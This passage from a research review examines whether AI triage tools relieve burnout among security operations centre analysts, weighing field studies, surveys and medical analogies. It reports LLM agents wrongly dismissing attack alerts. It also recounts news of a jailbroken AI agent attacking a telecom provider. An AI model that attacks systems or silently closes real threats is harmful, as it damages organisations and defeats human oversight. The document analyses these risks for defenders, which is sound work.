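A busy team could gain much more. In the ten-analyst example, saving 30% to 50% of the time spent on all 400 daily alerts would free 20 to 33 hours a day, the output of three to five and a half analysts. Utilization would fall from 1.11 to between 0.56 and 0.78, and the backlog would stop growing. If analysts used the tool on only 48% of alerts, as in the university SOC's last four weeks, utilization would fall to between 0.84 and 0.95. The team could then keep up, but at 0.95 it would have little slack. The number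 of analysts who adopt a tool can therefore matter as much as the time it saves per alert.

Under Amdahl's law, a tool can save half of an analyst's time only if the tasks it takes over used to fill at least half of that time. That is consistent with this SOC, where judgment was a small part of the work, but not with one whose analysts spend most of their time deciding what ambiguous evidence means.

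### How agents miss attacks

An agent that closes alerts without review could save far more time than one that drafts reports, but its mistakes would be harder to catch. Tsegai and colleagues tested how five common agent designs make such mistakes. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating an alert.

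Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The best was also the simplest, an agent that made a few searches and decided in one pass. Designs that searched longer, took a vote among several attempts or reviewed their own answers all used more computing power and missed more attacks.

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong machine or hour. A person can make the same mistake, but an experienced analyst may know that a certain server always produces logs and find their absence suspicious.

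Asking agents to check their own work increased their errors. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones into errors. Another corrected 25 but introduced 132 errors. The agents mostly reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more. They also did not consistently investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrong dismissal is the more harmful mistake.

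All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and current models would probably do better. But Tsegai and colleagues got a large improvement from the same model by reorganizing the work. In their design, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete search. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts while escalating 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five.

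The test was easier in one respect than a real alert queue. Two rules, both about errors on a web server, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than the new design. The agents didn't have this information, but a tool like AACT could learn it from past decisions. In a second simulated network with more varied attacks, the new design missed only one of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

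Attacks were also far more common in the test than in a real SOC. The new design wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. The supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied had about 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. At the same error rate, the agents would send its staff about 160 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 27 of the roughly 33 productive hours that a team of nine has on an average day. That is far less work than reviewing 13,800 alerts, but it would leave little time for anything else. At about 11 cents per alert, as in the test, the agents would also cost around $1,500 a day. A small open-weight model did about as well on a subset of the alerts, so the cost could fall a lot.

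Good results on past alerts may not last either. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026), two of whom work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, tested an agent on alerts from a large company's SOC. A language model revises the agent's written instructions, using analysts' past decisions, until the agent catches every threat among 100 earlier alerts. If no version of the instructions achieves this, all the alerts go to people.

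The researchers then tried the agent on 150 later alerts in each of four categories. It caught every threat in three categories but only 80.7% in the fourth. Each category contained only five to 66 threats, so the true miss rate could be several percent even where the agent caught them all. Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of closed alerts after deployment and revising the instructions as soon as a missed threat is found. As with AACT, people would still have to read some alerts that the tool labels harmless, and the SOC would learn of some misses only after they had happened.

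### Few tests with working analysts

Field studies like these make up only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed. Most of the studies they tabulate on connecting related alerts, for example, used public benchmarks or simulations. Such tests are useful for comparing methods, but they can't show whether analysts would use a tool or whether it would still work after the organization changed its systems.

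There is even less research on how security staff use generative AI. Thurner and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI tools with SOC practitioners, only two of which covered generative AI, each at a single organization. One was the eSentire study. In the other, Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months, with 18 participants from its security teams. The students and analysts together built assistants for tasks such as writing log queries and finding the root cause of an incident. The analysts were skeptical at first but came to use the assistants regularly.

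The Hahn and Banstola teams both adapted their tools to a single SOC and had researchers on hand to fix problems. Most buyers of a commercial product won't have that kind of support. Hahn's team also cites a less successful case, in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool that explained its reasoning, and the tool did not improve their accuracy.

### Did anyone get less tired?

These studies measured alerts, time, errors or tool use. None of the field studies at Sophos, eSentire and the university SOC measured fatigue, burnout or departures before and after staff adopted the tool. The laboratory tests of agents involved no analysts, so they could not have measured these effects.

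Claims about the tools often go beyond what the studies measured. Turcotte and colleagues list "significantly reducing alert fatigue" among their contributions, but they measured how many alerts analysts received, not how carefully analysts read them. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* introduces the eSentire study as showing that working with AI can improve "productivity, trust, and wellbeing", although the study's data were the questions that analysts typed. The study did not record whether anyone planned to leave, and the closest evidence was that some of the longer conversations appeared to be about résumés or performance reviews.

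Two of the six analysts in the university study left while the Companion was available, one of them within a week. Their departures are almost no evidence for or against the Companion, because turnover there is high anyway. Measuring its effect on turnover would have required a longer study and a comparison with earlier years or a similar SOC.

If Sundaramurthy and colleagues are right that repetitive work without learning causes burnout, a tool that does the lookups could reduce burnout even if analysts work just as many hours. A2 said that the Companion "takes time away from the boring procedural tasks" and left more time to analyze tickets in depth, but A2 was its heaviest user. Even if tickets take less time, the work might not feel easier if analysts spend the time saved checking the tool's output or receive more tickets.

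Measuring burnout would add little work to a field study. Banstola and colleagues interviewed each analyst before the Companion arrived and the three heaviest users afterwards, so they could have included a short burnout scale both times. Six analysts would be too few to show an average effect, but asking the same questions at a firm the size of eSentire might reveal a large one. CSIRO plans a follow-up to the eSentire study that will use two years of queries and analysts' accounts of their experience. Those accounts may show whether the analysts feel less tired, but without a measurement from before they had the assistant, it will be hard to tell how much of any change the AI caused.

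## Do AI tools move fatigue elsewhere?

An AI tool can cut the time an analyst spends on each ticket without making the workday easier. The analyst may spend the saved time checking the tool's verdicts, or working through difficult cases with no simple ones in between. The team may lose fewer hours to false positives but miss attacks because nobody questions the tool when it labels them harmless. If the tool takes over the work that used to train beginners, part of the strain may reach senior staff years later. Each of these ideas has some support, though most of it is indirect.

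### Checking a system that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Engineers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour at watching for something that hardly ever happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, explains that an operator who takes over needs more skill than before, because unusual situations call for a good understanding of the process. Operators develop that understanding through regular practice, which they may no longer get.

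Reviewing AI verdicts is a similar task. In the earlier example, a tool closed 900 of 1,200 daily alerts and wrongly closed 0.6 real ones a day, so about one in 1,500 closures was a mistake. Reviewing every closure for a minute would raise the team's utilization from 0.33 to 0.58, so the team has enough time. It would be harder to notice the one wrong verdict after agreeing with hundreds of correct ones. Mistakes would be about 15 times rarer than the malicious emails in the 1% group that Sawyer and Hancock tested.

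A better tool's errors are harder to spot because they are rarer. If it made half as many, only one in 3,000 items the reviewer checked would be wrong. But the SOC would usually still be better off. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, the better tool would miss 0.3 attacks a day, the same as the original tool with a reviewer who caught half of its mistakes.

People also tend to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. In a SOC, agreeing with a tool that an alert is harmless usually takes less effort than disagreeing, because an analyst who disagrees can't just close the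 ticket but has to investigate, write up the findings and perhaps wake somebody.

The university analysts who used the Companion often overruled it, so they weren't accepting its verdicts blindly. But most of their changes relabeled uncertain alerts as benign, which was also the quickest way to finish. Local knowledge explains many of these decisions, but it's less clear that the analysts would have reopened an alert the Companion had called harmless.

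This SOC also provides the best evidence that checking need not cancel the benefit. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that automation would be pointless if verifying a draft took longer than handling the ticket by hand. They concluded that easy verification did more for adoption than anything else, including accurate results. Besides adding screenshots, they let analysts rewrite the Companion's instructions so that it followed each analyst's own order of lookups and preferred report layout. An analyst who knows where each fact should appear can check a draft faster. But a screenshot can only confirm a lookup that the Companion made, so an analyst could still fail to notice that it had skipped a necessary one.

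Software developers have a similar problem with AI-written code. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of burnout among developers using generative AI, found that those with negative views of AI reported more strain, a heavier review burden and more insecurity. One had lost time "tracking down subtle bugs", while another with a positive view was glad to hand over tedious tasks. Bad experiences may cause negative views, or people who are already strained may be less patient with a new tool. Either way, the amount of checking seems to vary a lot between users, so some could be worse off even if the tools save time on average.

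A SOC could make errors less rare by planting some. Nine deliberately wrong closures a day among the 900 would raise the share of errors to about 1%, and the SOC could count how many its reviewers caught. Airport X-ray systems show screeners fake images of weapons for much the same reason. This wouldn't make the work less tedious, but managers could see whether the reviews were working.

### From false positives to missed attacks

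Thurner and colleagues interviewed people from 17 organizations, all of whom had used large language models. One chief information security officer told them, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". In almost every interview, the risk rated highest was over-reliance, which means accepting an AI tool's output without checking it enough. Interviewees worried about this mainly because it could lead to false negatives, where a real attack goes undetected.

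A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. Interviewees' explanations for over-reliance included time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity, and convincing model-generated arguments for wrong answers. Some also thought that people feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system. If exhaustion does make people check less, a worn-out team may be less able than a rested one to supervise a tool its SOC bought to relieve it.

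Thurner and colleagues classed the more dramatic claims as anticipated risks, and they don't describe any specific attack that a SOC missed because someone trusted a model. One SOC manager described how staff might skip a review because the model had been right so far, then skip more, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing the change. An analyst expected skills to erode until a SOC could no longer function without AI.

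The study's labels can also make a risk look better established than it is. Its tables mark a risk as experience-based if just one interviewee had encountered it, even if the others had all only imagined it, a problem the paper's reviewers pointed out. The interviewers also presented over-reliance as one of five risks to rate, which may have drawn attention to it. But security professionals have good reason to exaggerate how carefully they check things, so over-reliance could be more common than they admitted.

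AI tools still produce false positives, too. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Most interviewees wanted models to err toward false positives and leave the final check to people. This would reduce the risk of missed attacks but give analysts back some of the work the tools were supposed to remove.

How far a tool should lean that way depends on what each mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule from decision theory, under which an alert should go to a person if

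probability of attack ≥ cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, an alert is worth investigating when the probability of an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A person should therefore investigate an alert that the tool rates 90% likely to be harmless, since it has a 10% chance of being an attack. But an analyst who sees "90% harmless" may well close the ticket. Showing the recommended action alongside the probability might prevent this.

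Chowdhury and Tanvir report that badly matched confidence displays substantially increased missed attacks, but they tested this in a simulation without human analysts. In place of an analyst misled by the display, they used a rule that escalated alerts only at 70% confidence, compared with 50% in the baseline. Raising the threshold can't reduce misses, so the simulation can't show whether real analysts would behave this way.

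### Harder cases and less slack

When a tool removes the easy alerts, the remaining alerts are harder on average. Suppose 320 of the ten-analyst team's 400 daily alerts are easy and take five minutes each, while the other 80 take half an hour each. The total is still 4,000 minutes of work. If a tool closes all the easy alerts correctly, 2,400 minutes of work remain, all of it on hard alerts. The table shows how each analyst would spend the six productive hours in a day.

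| Team | Hard cases | Easy alerts | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts, no tool | 216 minutes | 144 minutes | none |
| Ten analysts with the tool | 240 minutes | none | 120 minutes |
| Seven analysts with the tool | 343 minutes | none | 17 minutes |

With the same ten analysts, the tool adds only 24 minutes of hard work a day for each analyst and leaves two hours free. If the employer cuts the team to seven, each analyst does almost 60% more hard work than before and has hardly any slack. The employer could also use up the spare time by connecting new detectors or taking on more customers. Whether the work becomes more tiring therefore depends at least as much on what managers do with the saved time as on the tool.

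Whether AI tools move fatigue elsewhere also depends on whether easy alerts give analysts a rest. The fieldworkers in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' study found repetitive tickets exhausting, and SOC staff told Crowley that meaningful work was the best way to retain them. For such analysts, a day of harder cases could be an improvement, especially if they can take real breaks. Others may welcome closing a few obvious false positives after a long investigation, and a new recruit may need a mix of easy and hard cases.

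No published study appears to have measured whether this denser work tires SOC analysts, and the closest evidence is indirect. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) announces a workforce survey by the SANS Institute and its certification body, GIAC, in which 61% of organizations reported that stress in their security teams had increased over two years. The most common cause was workload and understaffing, at 46%. James Lyne, the institute's chief executive, also mentioned emerging research on "AI fry", in which productivity tools increase burnout by making people switch constantly between tasks. He said nearly all the teams he talked to were working at about full capacity. If so, few teams have kept the two spare hours in the example. But attacks also increased over those two years, so stress might have risen even more without AI.

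### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

The full report on the same survey, SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), suggests that AI is changing entry-level work. Most of the 947 respondents were security leaders, and the rest worked in recruitment or human resources. When asked to choose up to three top impacts of AI on their teams, 49% chose less time on manual analysis, 48% chose automated workflows, and 16% chose reduced headcount. The 16% comes from the report's text, although the accompanying chart appears to show 18%. This figure is not quite the share of organizations that cut staff, since a respondent whose team had shrunk could have chosen three other impacts.

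SOC and security analysts were the most affected role, at 32%, followed by threat intelligence analysts at 26% and incident responders at 22%. The report's text calls these role reductions, but the chart's title refers to roles in which AI is "changing task composition". An analyst who now reviews AI verdicts could count under the second description without anyone losing a job. Even the reductions are not necessarily layoffs. In SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), the SANS speakers said the reductions could include hiring freezes and merged or redesigned roles.

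Cutting junior posts could still cause a shortage of senior staff years later. Suppose an industry has 100 senior analysts, 8% of whom leave each year, and half of all new juniors become senior after five years. To replace the eight who leave, employers must hire 16 juniors a year. If they hire only eight, the number of senior analysts stays the same for five years because earlier recruits are still being promoted. After that, only four juniors a year become senior, and five years later about 83 senior analysts remain. Employers who then want to reverse the decline must wait another five years for new recruits to gain experience.

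Each employer has a reason to let this happen. Training a junior is expensive, and another company may hire that person away as soon as they become productive. Experienced staff are already the hardest to find. In the SANS survey, 72% said mid-level, senior or expert posts were the hardest to fill, compared with 10% for the two most junior levels. AI may also increase the demand for experienced staff, since some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes.

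SANS calls the threat to junior careers an emerging hypothesis, and there are good reasons to treat it as only that. Crowley's SOC survey found no sign yet in hiring of a shift toward generalist analysts with strong AI skills. AI can also help beginners learn. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had deployed an AI system to train and test new employees at an office in India with high turnover, and reported that onboarding was much faster. Another had given juniors a searchable assistant so that they interrupted senior colleagues less often. In the example, if juniors became senior in three years instead of five, or if three-quarters of them got there instead of half, the shortage would be smaller or shorter. The shortage would also matter less if AI took over much of the senior work within ten years, which it might.

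But a junior who gets a quick, correct explanation from an assistant may finish the ticket without practicing how to investigate. Employers could guard against this by having juniors investigate some alerts before they see the AI verdict. This would leave less time for other alerts, but it would also provide an independent check on the tool.

The prospect of being replaced may itself be tiring. CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their Jobs* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,200 security professionals surveyed believed AI would significantly reduce the number of people needed for their current roles. Of these, 46% (about 37% of all respondents) expected this within two years. The headline goes further than the survey question, because respondents could expect a smaller team and still expect to keep their own jobs. Security vendors sponsored the survey, and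 the published figures don't separate incident responders from other staff.

Evidence from other occupations makes a link to burnout plausible. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites research by Zheng and Zhang that linked emotional exhaustion to workers' belief that AI could replace them. It also cites Kim and Lee's finding that required AI adoption was correlated with job stress, but less so among workers confident in using the tools. Training might therefore relieve some of the worry, though it wouldn't help if the employer intended to cut the team.

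### Two surveys, opposite headlines

In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), an Omdia survey of 500 people, 98% of respondents say that AI reduces alert fatigue, and 95% that it helps with staffing shortages. Rapid7 sells security software and monitoring services. Underhill (2026) drew almost the opposite conclusion in *AI Won't Fix Cybersecurity Burnout*, from a survey of 300 people for the security vendor Seemplicity. Those respondents worked an average of 10.8 hours of overtime a week, and 43% said that taking time off added to their stress because of the backlog waiting for them.

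Both could be right, because the survey questions were about different things. A respondent would answer "yes" whether AI had reduced alert fatigue a little or a lot. Someone whose team gets fewer useless alerts can also still work late on something else. The 98% covers only respondents who were already using AI, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Organizations that had tried a tool and given up on it would not be counted.

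Seemplicity's *Survey Finds 45% of Cybersecurity Leaders Work a "Sixth Day"* reports that 44% of respondents find their role emotionally exhausting more often than rewarding. It gives no figure from before they used AI, so it doesn't show whether AI increased or reduced the strain. If the same people had worked 15 hours of overtime a week two years earlier, the 10.8 hours reported now would be a considerable improvement.

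Neither survey included many people who read alerts. Seemplicity surveyed security leaders. According to Rapid7, 41% of Omdia's respondents were chief security officers or chief information security officers, and another 40% managed security operations. Only 3%, or about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders. Rapid7 contrasts worried executives with confident "frontline SOC teams", but it compares executives with operational managers, and the topic is AI vendors' handling of data rather than fatigue.

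Leaders dominate both surveys, so rank probably doesn't explain why their headline results differ, but it could explain why the 98% is so high. A manager can see the number of open alerts fall on a dashboard, while the analyst has to check the AI verdicts. In Crowley's survey, leaders also rated management's attention to staffing much higher than practitioners did. A survey of nearly 500 people by the vendor Abnormal AI may be a counterexample, since leaders and frontline analysts agreed that AI was central to the SOC's future. But in BetaNews' *AI moves from optional to essential in cybersecurity, according to new findings*, every respondent considered AI the top business priority for the SOC. Such complete agreement suggests the question left little room for other answers. People can also think AI is important without finding their work less tiring.

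The sponsors' headlines suit their commercial interests. Rapid7 can sell more AI-assisted monitoring if customers believe AI already works in SOCs. Seemplicity sells AI agents that help organizations fix security weaknesses, so it benefits if customers believe their teams are still overworked. Its co-founder told Underhill that AI was "the operational reset we've been waiting for", despite the article's title. Both companies could choose which questions to ask and which answers to put first.

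"Using AI" also covers very different arrangements. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of SOC operations. The other 43%, more than half of all users, used them outside any defined workflow. An analyst who occasionally pastes a command into a chatbot and a team whose agent closes hundreds of alerts would both count as users, although the agent could save far more work and miss far more attacks. Without a defined workflow, it may also be unclear who should check the output, so some analysts may check everything and others nothing.

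Perhaps the most useful finding in the Omdia survey is that 41% of respondents worried about over-reliance on AI even though 97% reported positive outcomes from it, so many must have done both. A better survey would ask analysts themselves how many hours they spend checking AI output and how often they skip the check, and would measure their exhaustion on a validated scale.

### What medicine has measured

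Researchers have measured the effects more directly among doctors, who have used AI in ways that resemble several of these changes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days of using software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. The share with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no comparison group, but a smaller randomized trial at the University of Wisconsin also found that a note-taking tool reduced exhaustion.

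This is encouraging for tools that write incident reports, but it's weaker evidence about AI triage. A doctor was present at the appointment and can check the draft against memory, while an analyst who reviews an AI verdict often hasn't seen the underlying evidence and has to look it up.

Radiologists' work is closer to triage, since they search images for rare signs of disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China and found burnout among 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of the others. The difference is small, and a single survey can't show that AI caused it, since hospitals with heavier workloads may have adopted AI sooner. Still, the result suggests that giving people AI for their main task doesn't reliably reduce burnout.

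The clearest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn. But the study was observational, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the decline.

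Analysts could lose skills in the same way, but the size of the effect will probably differ. Colonoscopy requires the same visual search every time, whereas analysts combine many kinds of evidence. Attackers, unlike growths in the colon, also change their methods to avoid detection. Lost skills could therefore do more harm in a SOC, because the tool is most likely to need an analyst's help when an attack is new.

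### A trial that could settle it

To find out whether AI reduces fatigue or moves it, several large monitoring firms could randomly assign SOC teams to three groups for a year. One group would work as before. The second would get an AI triage tool and take on more alerts as the tool saved time. The third would get the same tool but keep its original workload, with the saved time reserved for breaks, training, and improving detection rules. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the tool from the effect of how managers use the saved time.

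Researchers would need to measure more than the number of closed tickets:

| Where the strain might go | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Checking AI output | Minutes spent on review, and the share of planted wrong verdicts that analysts catch |
| Missed attacks | The share of realistic test attacks that the whole team catches, including those the tool closes |
| Harder cases | Time on difficult investigations, length of breaks, and exhaustion on a validated scale every three months |
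| Lost or undeveloped skills | Results of investigations without AI, separately for junior and senior analysts |

All the teams would take the same measurements for several months before the trial began. Interviews could then explain unexpected results, such as a team that became faster but no less tired. If exhaustion fell only in the third group, employers would have good reason to protect the saved time. If exhaustion fell in both groups with the tool but those groups also missed more test attacks, the tool would have made the work easier but weakened security.

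The trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 15 teams of ten to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate fall in exhaustion (0.4 standard deviations), assuming teammates' scores were only slightly correlated. That is 450 analysts in total, ten times as many as in the eSentire study. Detecting a fall in annual attrition from 20% to 15% would take about 900 analysts in each group, before allowing for similarities within teams.

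A year would also be too short to measure the supply of senior staff. Researchers would have to follow the junior analysts for perhaps five years and record who left, who was promoted and how well those who stayed could investigate an unfamiliar attack. The tools would change several times in that time, so the researchers would be comparing ways of training people alongside AI rather than the effects of any one product.

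## Is staff capacity the real limit, or is something else?

The limit on defense is the factor whose increase would improve defense most if the others stayed the same. Suppose 100 attacks reach an organization. Its detectors raise useful alerts for 80 of them, and staff investigate 60% of those alerts in time and contain 90% of the attacks they investigate. The organization stops about 43 attacks. It would stop 72 if staff investigated every alert in time, but only 54 with perfect detectors and 48 with perfect containment. Staff capacity is the limit here, but once staff could keep up with the alerts, better detectors would help most.

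In the example, investigating ten percentage points more of the alerts stops seven more attacks, while detecting ten points more of the attacks stops five more. If the improvement in detection costs half as much, though, it stops more attacks per dollar. Adding staff also doesn't help them respond to attacks that go undetected. At the supercomputing center, four of the 11 successful attacks set off no useful network alert.

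### The "binding constraint"

In the 2026 SANS survey report, Crowley calls human capital "the binding constraint", but the 69 leaders were asked what most limits their ability to fund security priorities, not what most limits their defense. A manager who has money for a tool but can't get approval for a new post would name headcount, whether or not another analyst would stop more attacks than the tool.

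When asked for the single biggest barrier to using their SOC's capabilities, the same leaders most often chose poor visibility across the organization (24%). Practitioners most often chose a lack of skilled staff, but only 14% did.

These answers may describe the same problem. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* argues that a thinly staffed team leaves parts of the network unmonitored, so leaders can't see what they are missing and struggle to justify more posts. If so, staffing would be the deeper limit. But the survey didn't test this, and visibility can be poor for other reasons. The university in Kokulu and colleagues' study, for example, had no list of its students' devices, and more analysts would not have given it one.

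Crowley also gives two explanations for why more capable SOCs graded their technology higher, at an average of 2.76 compared with 2.14 for less capable ones. In the section for leaders, Crowley attributes the gap to skilled practitioners, but in the key findings, to collecting all data in the SIEM. Both could be true if skilled teams also collect data better, but then the gap can't show what hiring alone would achieve. The grades also measure satisfaction with tools rather than attacks stopped.

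A September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit that reports software flaws, is better evidence for the staffing claim. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding, and needed another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to assemble in person. If a team on duty had responded within an hour and then taken the same nine hours, it would have contained the attack about 18 hours sooner.

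DIVD spent some of those 19 hours making a containment plan, which it could have prepared in advance without more staff. The 19-minute detection time is uncertain. Columbus dates the break-in to September 21, but Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure*, writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on September 24. If both dates are right, the 19 minutes must have been measured from a later stage of the attack.

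### Skills or headcount

A team can have enough people but too few who can do the hardest work. Suppose only two of ten analysts can investigate break-ins to the company's cloud systems. Together they have 60 productive hours a week, but these cases take 70. The backlog of cloud cases grows even if the other eight analysts have time to spare, and training one of them would help more than hiring three beginners.

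Many employers seem to see skills as a bigger problem than headcount. In the SANS and GIAC workforce survey, 60% said the greater challenge was a skills gap in their current team, and 40% said it was being unable to hire enough people. The split was 52% to 48% a year earlier. SANS and GIAC sell training and certifications, so they benefit from this result. The answer options may also have affected it. For example, an employer that could easily find candidates but had frozen hiring might choose the skills gap because it wasn't exactly "unable to hire".

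Skills gaps can also result from a lack of staff time. Respondents named budget (36%) and time (21%) as the main obstacles to closing them, ahead of a lack of qualified candidates (17%), and 60% chose a lack of time as an obstacle to training. A week's training for each of ten analysts takes about 2% of the team's year. A team at a utilization of 0.80 would barely be affected, but one with a growing backlog would fall further behind before the training brought any benefit.

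The same survey links skills gaps to slower incident response (47%) and breaches (27%). These figures reflect opinions about causes, like those from polls attributing breaches to burnout. They still suggest that headcount is a poor measure of capacity, because people who can't do the work don't reduce the backlog.

### Holes that a rested team would still have

Some attacks succeed because of weaknesses that have little to do with who is reading alerts. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an AI agent that attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organizations hosted on its systems. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco fixed in August 2026, then exploited flaws first cataloged in 2020 and 2013. It also reported reaching millions of patient records in a database that still had its default credentials. The security firm Malbear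 Labs found these claims in the agent's files, and it is unclear whether any victim confirmed them.

Microsoft similarly describes the core failure as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" in its annual report, quoted in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Standing access means permissions that people or programs hold all the time, even when they don't need them. An intruder who takes over an account with wide standing access can reach many systems without breaking into each one.

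Good design can also limit the damage when no patch exists. Attackers used two flaws unknown to the software's developers to gain full control of DIVD's helpdesk server within seconds, too fast for any analyst to act. Muncaster reports that they went on to reach other services and steal data. DIVD credited its response team and its existing network segmentation, which separates a network into parts, with stopping them from going deeper.

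Replacing old servers and removing excess permissions also takes staff time. Suppose an engineer needs 60 hours to retire a server that causes five false positives a day, each taking ten minutes. Retiring it saves that much time in 72 days and permanently removes a way in for attackers. An overloaded team may never find those 60 hours, which is the capability trap again. But often the person needed is outside the SOC. If nobody knows which department owns a server, a security engineer with a free month may still not get permission to turn it off.

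### Burnout as a symptom

Managers decide budgets, priorities and who may change which systems, so bad management could cause both burnout and weak defense. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, argues that a new detection rule in government can take weeks to go live because it has to pass a change board, a committee that approves changes to systems. Suppose engineers need four days to write a rule and the board takes three weeks to approve it. Doubling the number of engineers might cut the total from 25 days to 23, while approving the rule in two days would cut it to six.

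This is one practitioner's account, and change boards exist to catch bad rules, which can flood analysts with alerts or block legitimate work. But the account shows how a team can have enough people and still be slow. Waiting weeks to fix a rule that produces false positives every day could also make analysts cynical. Their burnout would then be a symptom of the slow process, which time off would not fix.

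Burnout is more than a symptom of bad management if it also weakens defense. If bad management exhausts analysts and they miss attacks as a result, relieving their exhaustion would prevent some misses even if management stayed bad. But bad management can also leave servers unpatched for reasons unrelated to exhaustion, and relieving the exhaustion would then improve analysts' lives without getting the servers patched. Both probably happen. A study that compares burnt-out teams with healthy ones can't separate the two effects unless it also measures how well each organization is run.

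Leaders seem to mean well. In Crowley's survey, 75% of respondents said management understands that technology works only when skilled people run it. But 35% said that, when setting funding, management takes the SOC's recommendations and sometimes overrides them. Management also imposes hiring freezes, so evidence of a staff shortage can also point to a management problem. The two explanations suggest different remedies only if managers could improve defense more by doing something other than adding staff.

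### When an attack takes minutes

A larger team makes no difference if an intruder finishes before anyone can open an alert. Breakout time, a common measure of attackers' speed, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was almost two hours in the company's 2018 report, so much of the decline came before attackers had capable AI agents. CrowdStrike's chief executive described even the 27-second case as "human speed with better tools".

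AI agents can be even faster. An executive at the company told Columbus that people at keyboards issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. In December, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) described an intrusion at an internet provider in which several steps ran in parallel. Microsoft linked it to an AI attack platform but couldn't tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work.

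Other attacks last much longer. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports a case from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response business. The table compares these cases with others that Columbus collected and one from a later CrowdStrike report.

| Attack | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group, 2026 | Account takeover to data theft | under 5 minutes |
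| Internet provider | First recovered command to querying customer records | about 7 minutes |
| Same internet provider | Planting malicious code on three more servers | within 13 minutes |
| AI agent on an Amazon decoy system | Complete attack | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| Unit 42's fastest cases | First access to data theft | 72 minutes |
| AI-assisted breach of a large company's network | Whole intrusion | under 10 hours |
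| European telecom provider | Whole campaign | more than two weeks |

The ten-analyst team shows that extra staff make the most difference against attacks of intermediate speed. At a utilization of 0.80, an alert waits an average of two minutes and takes ten to triage, so an analyst reaches a decision after about 12 minutes. At 0.99, a decision takes an hour or more, depending on how much the time per alert varies. With an average breakout time of 29 minutes, the team at 0.80 has a chance to stop the intruder at the first machine, while the team at 0.99 usually doesn't. If the attacker reaches customer records in seven minutes, even a team with no queue would be too late, because triage alone takes ten. If the attack lasts ten hours, both teams have time to respond.

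This assumes that the attack raises an alert at once and that the analyst recognizes it. It also leaves out the time needed to act. An analyst who decides after 12 minutes but then spends 20 more finding someone with authority to disconnect a server has still taken longer than the average breakout time.

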